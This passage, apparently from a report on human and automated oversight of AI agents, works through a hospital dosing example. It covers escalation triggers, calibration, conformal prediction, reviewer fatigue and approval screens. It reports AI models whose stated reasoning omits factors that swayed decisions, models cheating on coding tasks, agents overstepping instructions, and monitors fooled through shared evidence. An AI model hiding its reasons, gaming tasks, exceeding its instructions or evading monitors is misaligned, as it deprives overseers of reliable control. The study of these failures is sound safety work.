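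The same problem appears in real decisions, not only in tests with planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications, and looked for details that affected a model's decisions but were missing from its stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with the same level of debt, the model treated the debt as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The overall shift is small, but reading either explanation alone would not reveal it.

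Some researchers have argued that such failures occur only on easy tasks, where a model can settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. If the model needs to write out its reasoning to get the answer, they argue, the text should show what mattered. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a thyroid diagnosis task. The study used cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without written reasoning, and ran each one many times with and without a given fact about the patient.

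Suppose a model is right in 50% of runs when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 40% when it does not. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on that fact. Bürger and colleagues used this method and found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned using it. Sex may well be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, but a doctor reading the explanation would not know that it had affected the answer.

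The main results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the largest model tested had 31 billion, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems. The method also gives a rate across many answers and cannot show whether the patient's sex influenced any single diagnosis.

Written reasoning is still a good source of leads. Bürger and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors with access to this reasoning reliably caught models cheating on programming tasks. They expect the reasoning to be most informative when a model has to think about the matter in question for many steps in a row. If the agent wrote "Monday's result shows failing kidneys", the investigator would know which substitution to try first. But mentioning a fact doesn't prove that it influenced the outcome, since a model could list every fact in the record, including those that had no effect. Not mentioning a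 fact is even weaker evidence that it had no influence. An investigator who suspects that the patient's sex affected the dose needs to remove it from the input and run the agent again to find out, whatever the reasoning says.

### Explanations from inside the network

Measurements of a model's internal activity can help people find failed runs. Naagarajan and Streif recorded this activity at each step of an agent's run and scored how far it strayed from the pattern in successful runs. Given a failed run and a successful one, the score ranked the failed run as more suspicious 78.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for transcript length. The advantage shrank for failures without tool errors, where the score was right 62.4% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to choose which runs a person should review first. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, and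 it doesn't show what went wrong.

Circuit discovery is meant to explain a behaviour by finding a small set of connections in the network that produces it. An auditor could rely on the result only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with the single task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Mahale varied seven analytic choices, such as how to switch off a connection and how to score the result, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

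In 73.2% of pairs of analyses, the two statements differed. Some differed only on the circuit's size, but the two most common statements contradicted each other, since one placed the behaviour in the network's early layers and the other in its late layers. Among analyses that used the same scoring method, the most influential of the seven choices, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which layers mattered most, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. This is the fairest measure of whether analysts would locate the behaviour in the same place, and it is still high for evidence in a dispute.

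The circuits disagreed less often than random circuits of equal size, so they were not arbitrary. Results from one small model and one task may not hold for the models that hospitals use. Mahale proposes that anyone who offers such an explanation as evidence should run the full range of defensible analyses and report what share of them support it. The study's loosest standard would require 80% of the analyses to agree, but 41.1% supported the most common statement about GPT-2 small.

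## Deciding when to call in a person

An investigation into the halved dose begins after the patient has received it. To prevent the harm, the hospital has to decide in advance which of the agent's 200 daily proposals a pharmacist should review first. A pharmacist who had to review all of them would have little time for each and might start approving them by habit. To hold only some, the hospital needs triggers, which are conditions that send a proposal to a reviewer.

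### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example in the hospital | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Any dose change above 20%, any patient under 18, any drug whose effects are irreversible | Harm of a kind nobody listed |
| Low confidence | The agent puts its chance of being right below 90% | Errors the agent is sure about |
| Unfamiliar input | A body weight outside the range in the test cases | An ordinary-looking case with a wrong value |
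| Disagreement | Two models, or five runs of one model, propose different doses | Errors they all make |
| Request for help | The agent reports that two blood tests conflict | Problems the agent doesn't notice |

Fixed rules are the easiest to audit, because anyone with the log can check whether a change exceeded 20%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends them wherever a violation can be defined exactly, since asking a model to judge such a case adds variation but no useful judgement. They still need careful wording. An agent that cuts a dose by 15% twice in one day stays within a 20% limit on single changes but reduces the dose by 28%. The hospital should therefore apply the limit to the total change over a day or longer.

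When nobody can say in advance which cases are hard, disagreement between AI outputs is a useful sign that a person should decide. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), several AI agents screened research papers and people decided the cases on which the agents did not reach a consensus. This improved the screening but took more of the reviewers' time. Repeated runs of one agent can also show disagreement. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that sorts readings from patients at home by urgency. It gave the same answer in all five runs for 83% of cases, so a hospital could send the other 17% to a clinician.

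Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second check misses 80% of the errors the first missed, 8% get past both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule at the same level of safety. In the hospital, a second model that also reads Monday's blood test would add little.

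An agent's request for help does nothing unless somebody receives it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model label 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 14 of them, an agent only voiced uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", and no other agent acted on it. People have not yet checked these labels, but the remedy is simple enough to adopt anyway. The hospital can give its agent a tool call that stops the run and opens a case, so that a request for help doesn't get lost in other text.

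### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, H the loss if it is, d the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action, and c the cost of one review. If the action goes ahead without review, the expected loss is p × H. With a review, harm occurs only if the action is harmful and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × H + c. The review is worth having when it lowers the total, which happens when

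p × H × d > c.

Suppose a review costs £10 and a harmful dose costs £50,000 on average, counting treatment, compensation and a value for the patient's suffering. If the pharmacist catches 80% of harmful doses, the threshold is p = 10 / (50,000 × 0.8) = 0.00025, or one in 4,000. The hospital should hold any proposal with a higher chance of harm than that. If the pharmacist catches only 20%, the threshold rises to 0.001, or one in 1,000.

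Weaker review raises the threshold because each review prevents less harm for the same £10. Proposals with a chance of harm between one in 4,000 and one in 1,000 no longer justify a review, but they are as dangerous as before. The formula compares only two options, but the hospital could also forbid the agent from taking this kind of action and have staff do the work. Suppose this costs £200 per case in staff time and 1% of the agent's proposals of this kind are harmful.

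| Option | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | £500 |
| A pharmacist who catches 80% reviews the proposal | £110 |
| A pharmacist who catches 20% reviews the proposal | £410 |
| Staff do the work without the agent | £200 |

The hospital should let the agent propose doses if a good reviewer checks them. If the reviewer is poor, it should forbid the action, although a review would still be better than letting the agent act alone. A review after an irreversible action has a d of zero, so it can't be justified as prevention at any value of p.

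The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer does by rejecting a good proposal. It also holds c constant, although each review takes longer when the queue is long. For this reason, Jarmak advises converting every false-alarm rate into a number of cases. A trigger that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million such actions.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows p for a particular patient. Fixed rules partly avoid this problem, because they select cases where H is large and even a small p justifies a review. The other four kinds of trigger are meant to identify cases where p is high.

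### Letting the agent decide only some cases

In selective classification, a system decides the cases it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides automatically, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage shows how much the error rate changes with each extra percentage point of automation.

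Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical case, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They aimed for each system and its reviewers together to be right at least 76% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence, and assumed that clinicians would resolve 90% of the escalated cases correctly.

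| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the system decides every case | 27.5% | 27.2% |
| Errors on the half it is most confident about | 16.3% | 20.8% |
| Share of cases sent to a clinician to meet the target | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the target is still met | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were right. An organisation that compared only their accuracy would miss this difference.

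The exact size of the gap means less, since a system that uses only a few confidence values offers only a few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold made it far more reliable than the target required. The 90% figure for clinicians is an assumption, and 76% would be a low target for decisions about treatment.

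With a fixed accuracy target, less accurate reviewers must see more cases, whereas under the cost formula they saw fewer. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, its confidence doesn't help predict which decisions are right, and the hospital wants 80% of final decisions to be right. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, they must see half the cases. If they are right 80% of the time, they must see all of them, so the agent's decisions no longer save any work.

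### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The formula needs calibrated confidence because it uses the actual value of p. A threshold set by trial, like those Chatrath and colleagues used, only needs confidence to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

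Confidence scores from the 16 systems in the study were a poor guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the systems gave the right one higher confidence 56 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless score. More accurate systems were no better at this than less accurate ones. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, but they were right only 75 to 79% of the time on the half of cases they were most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a clinician.

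These results come from one task and one way of asking for confidence, and newer models may do better. A hospital should measure the match on its own cases before it relies on a threshold, and again whenever the model changes. It also needs a rule for missing confidence values. Chatrath and colleagues treated them as zero, which put those cases at the front of the review queue.

### Taking the reviewer into account

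A confidence threshold accounts for how likely the agent is to be wrong, but not for whether the reviewer is likely to do better. Learning to defer addresses this by training a rule on the errors of both the agent and the reviewer. If the agent is right on 70% of doses for newborns, the general pharmacist on duty on 60%, and the children's specialist on 95%, the rule would send those cases to the specialist but not to the general pharmacist.

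To train such a rule, the hospital needs records of reviewers' decisions and a reliable way to tell who was right. That can be hard to get. In *From Days to Minutes*, two clinicians judging the same case chose the same level of urgency only 59.7% of the time on average. The rule also goes out of date when staff or models change.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the hospital has 99 past cases with a known correct dose, and wants sets that are right at least 90% of the time:

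1. For each past case, it calculates a score for how unlikely the model found the correct dose, such as one minus the probability the model gave it.
2. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its cutoff. In general, with n past cases and an allowed error rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every possible dose whose score is no higher than the cutoff.
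4. If exactly one dose remains, the agent may act. Otherwise the case goes to a pharmacist.

The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones. The score of its correct dose is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct dose. This is true even if the model is uncalibrated or poor, though a poor model produces larger sets and more escalations.

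The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. A new model version, a new ward or a change in laboratory equipment can break this assumption, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The hospital can therefore rely on it least when inputs are unfamiliar.

The 90% is also an average over all patients. If 5% of patients are children, the method could be right for 92% of adults and only 52% of children and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee doesn't apply to the automatic decisions alone, either. If the agent acts alone in half of all cases and every error falls in that half, 20% of its automatic doses are wrong. A hospital that cares about children's doses or automatic doses needs to measure the error rate for that group separately.

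### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The best evidence that a risk score can safely direct human attention comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

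The system scored scans in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. If the system failed to produce a score, the scan got the standard double reading. The radiologists could see the score. For scans scored 8 or higher, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after reading the scan without them.

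| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers does not prove that a method is better, because some of them might never have caused harm. The main test was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found a rate 12% lower in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to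 18% higher, so the trial did not show a real reduction. It did rule out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set for calling the new method no worse. AI-supported reading also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

This is much stronger evidence than a test on stored cases, since the trial followed real decisions through to later diagnoses. It supports a design in which the score determines whether one or two radiologists read a scan, with at least one reading every scan. The radiologists also overruled the system often. They were told to recall women whose scans were in the highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Because the system both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from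 the sorting. It also used a single AI product in one part of Sweden.

An AI score can also add human review instead of reducing it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI result. Any scan the AI scored above a set threshold then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This doesn't reduce the number of first readings, but a low score can't remove a human reader.

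### Confident errors

The main weakness of a confidence threshold is that it never escalates an error the system is confident about. On Tuesday evening, the hospital's agent might report 98% confidence in the halved dose, because Monday's blood test justified the cut and nothing else the agent has read gives it reason for doubt. Raising the threshold to 95% would send the pharmacist more cases but would not escalate this one.

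In the clinical audits, the system decided 264 of the 375 test cases without review at the threshold chosen for Claude Sonnet 5. Based on the published reliability figure, about 43 of those verdicts were wrong. These errors were among the answers the system was most confident about, and no clinician would have seen them.

Mammography has a similar problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared an older and a newer version of one AI system on past scans. The upgrade helped most with cancers that radiologists were already finding. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the scans from women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some of these cancers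 were probably not visible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them all.

Triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence can catch some errors the agent is confident about. The 20% rule would hold the halved dose however confident the agent was. But rules cover only the errors somebody foresaw, and the hospital may never learn about the rest if nobody checks the automatic decisions.

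### Sampling the decisions nobody escalated

Checking a random sample of the automatic decisions can reveal errors that the escalation triggers miss. An error made with high confidence is as likely to be sampled as one made with low confidence. Escalated cases can't show how common confident errors are, because the triggers selected those cases for being unusual.

The sample size calculation uses the same formula as the repeated checks on a hosted model. If a share q of automatic decisions is wrong, the hospital needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) checks, or roughly 3 / q, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For example, the triggers could hold 50 of the 200 daily proposals, and a pharmacist could check 10 of the other 150.

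| Error rate to detect | Checks needed | Time at 10 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 0.025% | 11,982 | More than 3 years |

The last row is the one-in-4,000 threshold from the cost formula. A small daily sample can reveal within a month that 1% of automatic doses are wrong, but would take years to show that the agent is safe enough to act alone when an error costs £50,000. If a pharmacist reviewed all 200 proposals a day, the hospital would have enough checks in 60 days. This is a good reason to start with full review and relax it later. The count of checks has to start again whenever the agent changes substantially.

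These numbers hold only if the pharmacist catches every error. Detecting a 1% error rate takes 373 checks if the pharmacist catches 80% of errors, and 1,497 if the pharmacist catches 20%. The pharmacist should therefore work from the patient's full record, because someone who sees only the agent's summary, with Monday's blood test in it, is likely to approve the same wrong dose.

Small samples are common in practice. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a system of AI agents that selects and analyses research papers, uses an agent from a different model family to recheck 30 random decisions at each of three steps. At one step the recheck agreed with 90% of the original decisions, but with only 30 checks the true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%. Even 30 checks with no disagreements could not rule out an error rate of 9%. The researchers who built the system also checked 30 papers per step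 themselves, and they fairly call this a sanity check.

Jarmak recommends sampling more heavily where the triggers are likely to fail and weighting the results to match the real mix of cases. Suppose the hospital finds 2 errors in 200 automatic decisions for adults and 20 errors in 200 for patients with rare conditions. The raw error rate is 5.5%. If only 5% of automatic decisions concern rare conditions, the true overall rate is about 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. The raw rate is almost four times too high, but without the extra checks the hospital might not have noticed the 10% error rate for rare conditions.

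Sampling shows how often errors occur but prevents few of them. If a pharmacist checks 10 of every 150 automatic decisions, 14 out of 15 errors still reach the patient, even when the checks happen before the dose changes. The value of sampling depends on what the hospital does with the errors it finds. If sampling turned up a case like Tuesday's, engineers could add a rule that holds any proposal when the record contains a newer blood test than the one the agent used, whatever the agent's confidence level.

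## How well people review what reaches them

Triggers and samples protect patients only if the pharmacist recognises the wrong doses they turn up. The earlier cost example compared a pharmacist who catches 80% of harmful doses with one who catches 20%. In a large test published in August 2026, people approving an AI agent's commands caught 13.6%.

### A test of 1,053 reviewers

The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software. It originally asked the user to approve each command. In "auto mode", a separate AI model checks the commands instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode, and gave the evidence for the change.

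A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one routine approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

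| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Together, they and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone. A hospital that hopes people will catch what an automatic check misses might therefore gain little from adding them.

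The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers may have grown tired, or they may have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing so many.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may look harder at larger decisions, although a user can also reject a safe plan because they want something else built.

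The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The published results also don't include how often the testers rejected safe commands, so the comparison covers only one of the two possible errors. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the 13.6% may not apply to pharmacists, who know the drugs and are responsible for the patient.

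The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The automatic check also has weaknesses. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, partly because the check did not cover some file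 edits. The programmer Simon Willison (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode allowed and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

When auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code switches to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. The most troublesome sessions therefore go to the kind of reviewer who did badly in the test, although the repeated blocks at least warn that reviewer that something is wrong.

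Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (live systems that others depend on). Dose changes are at least as serious, so the study is a good argument for measuring how well the pharmacist reviews them but a poor one for removing the pharmacist. In the earlier example, where 1% of proposals were harmful, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of the harmful ones would bring the expected cost to £442 per case, compared with £200 for having staff do the work without the agent.

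### Approving less and interrupting more

Many users had already stopped approving each command before the default changed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes data that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps versus about 5% for new users.

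Anthropic's interpretation is that new users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Manual approval was the default setting, according to the company's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so part of the shift may just be users adjusting the product to their taste as they got to know it.

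The higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. When people gave a reason for interrupting, 32% were supplying missing technical context or a correction, but 17% thought the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% already had enough help to continue alone. Interrupting also works only if somebody notices the problem while it can still be undone. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can take back a dose of medicine after the patient has swallowed it.

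### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as they work, escalating more cases can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple formula for the chance that a reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the action's place in the reviewer's queue and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of cases they can handle before their judgement declines. Beyond C, reliability drops by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is fully reliable up to the 25th case, right half the time at the 50th, and right 20% of the time from the 65th onwards.

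Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, having labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation sent actions that scored above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the tired reviewer approved it. Escalating a larger share of actions reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second.

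| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all actions are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation in which no human reviewed any actions. Turan states that the advantage of escalating fewer cases follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers did worse later on, which supports the direction of Turan's curve but not its numbers.

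The formula is still useful for comparing ways to organise the hospital's work. Suppose harmful proposals are equally likely at any point in the day's queue. A pharmacist with a capacity of 25 who reviewed all 200 proposals would catch, on average, 38% of the harmful ones. If the same pharmacist reviewed only 50, they would catch 87% of the harmful ones in that group. Reviewing 50 is therefore better only if the triggers put at least 44% of all harmful proposals into the group. If the hospital picked the 50 at random, they would contain about a quarter of the harmful proposals, and full review would be safer even though the pharmacist would tire.

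### Checking without finding the error

People also miss errors when they have only just started and aren't yet tired. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, or an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. A pharmacist who approves the halved dose without opening Tuesday's blood test makes an error of commission. If the agent fails to propose a change that another patient needs, and the pharmacist therefore never looks at that patient, that is an error of omission.

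Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve a system's work get less practice at doing that work themselves, and so become less able to judge it. The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more reliable the machine, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and they did not follow any reviewers over time.

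Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people supervise a coding agent to see where their checking went wrong. Each person completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made an automatic test fail, and one with a "silent" defect that the test did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

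In the first round, participants found and fixed 27.8% of the silent defects. After seeing how their first three programs had performed, they fixed 51.4% in the second round. Participants left the defect in place in 43 of the tasks for which they rated their confidence, and in 34 of those (79%) they gave a rating of four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to which approvals need a second check.

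Most participants did check. Across both rounds, there were 71 usable attempts at a task with a silent defect, and most of them got some way towards finding it:

| How far the participant got | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

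Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, the hospital's pharmacist could spend several minutes confirming that 50 mg is half of 100 mg and suits a patient with failing kidneys, when the only useful check is whether the kidneys are still failing.

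Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Fix rates also varied by defect, from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the easiest, and they may differ in real projects because the tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects.

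Some reviewers resist automation bias. Radiologists in the MASAI breast-screening trial, for example, often overruled the system's highest-risk scores. They were specialists who read each scan as part of their normal work, whereas Anthropic's testers were repeatedly interrupted by requests they had to judge.

### When an oversight rule makes a bad system acceptable

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight, a duty that also appears in AI law. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide this oversight. Some policies require "meaningful" oversight, to rule out merely signing off on the output. Green argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because people with the authority to overrule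 an algorithm still often fail to recognise when they should.

Green's second objection is that such a rule can do harm even when everybody follows it. An agency can justify using a flawed system by pointing to the human overseer as the safeguard, so the rule makes the system look acceptable without improving it. If someone gets hurt, the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer. In the hospital, managers might buy an agent with a known weakness on kidney patients because a pharmacist will approve every dose, and then blame the pharmacist for Tuesday's error.

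Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process. The proposal's weakness is that it compares a system and its overseer with an ideal, when unaided staff also make mistakes. A hospital could reject an agent with an imperfect reviewer and keep a process that harms more patients. Requiring evidence would still improve that decision, provided the hospital also measured how often its staff get doses wrong without the agent.

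### Showing the evidence beside the request

A better approval screen has some of the most direct evidence of any proposed remedy. A request can look harmless if the screen leaves out the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the full invoices.

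The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
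| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising them may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after statistical adjustment the 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 points more. The extra information also took reviewers more time and effort. At the volunteers' speeds, a pharmacist would need about 54 minutes to review 200 proposals with the short description and 111 minutes with the organised evidence. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than a pharmacist who sees one harmful dose in a hundred.

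For the halved dose, the most valuable addition would be one line giving the dates of the blood test the agent used and of the latest one on record. The hospital's software should take both dates from the laboratory system, not from the agent.

### Fewer decisions and an automatic first check

Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer all of an agent's changes together after it finishes a logical unit of work. The higher rejection rate for Claude Code's plans fits this advice, but nobody randomly assigned users to judge plans or single commands. Reviewers can also miss details when they make larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do.

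*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In a simulated day, 113 people outside the software industry supervised an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model passed on to them. The third group set standing rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

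| | Approved every action | Automatic first check | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the person saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts did not produce better decisions. The automatic check referred all seven excessive actions to people, who still approved almost half. The standing-rules group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the moment of action. Some approvals may have been sensible, since most people in every group allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. Yan also recruited part of the standing-rules group separately, so it may have differed from the others.

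In Anthropic's study, the automatic first check itself blocked the dangerous commands and outperformed people by a wide margin. In Yan's study, the check chose which actions people should see, and they decided no better than those who saw everything. The hospital could use both designs, with software that refuses any dose based on an outdated blood test and a pharmacist who judges the cases that need clinical knowledge.

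### Rotation and planted errors

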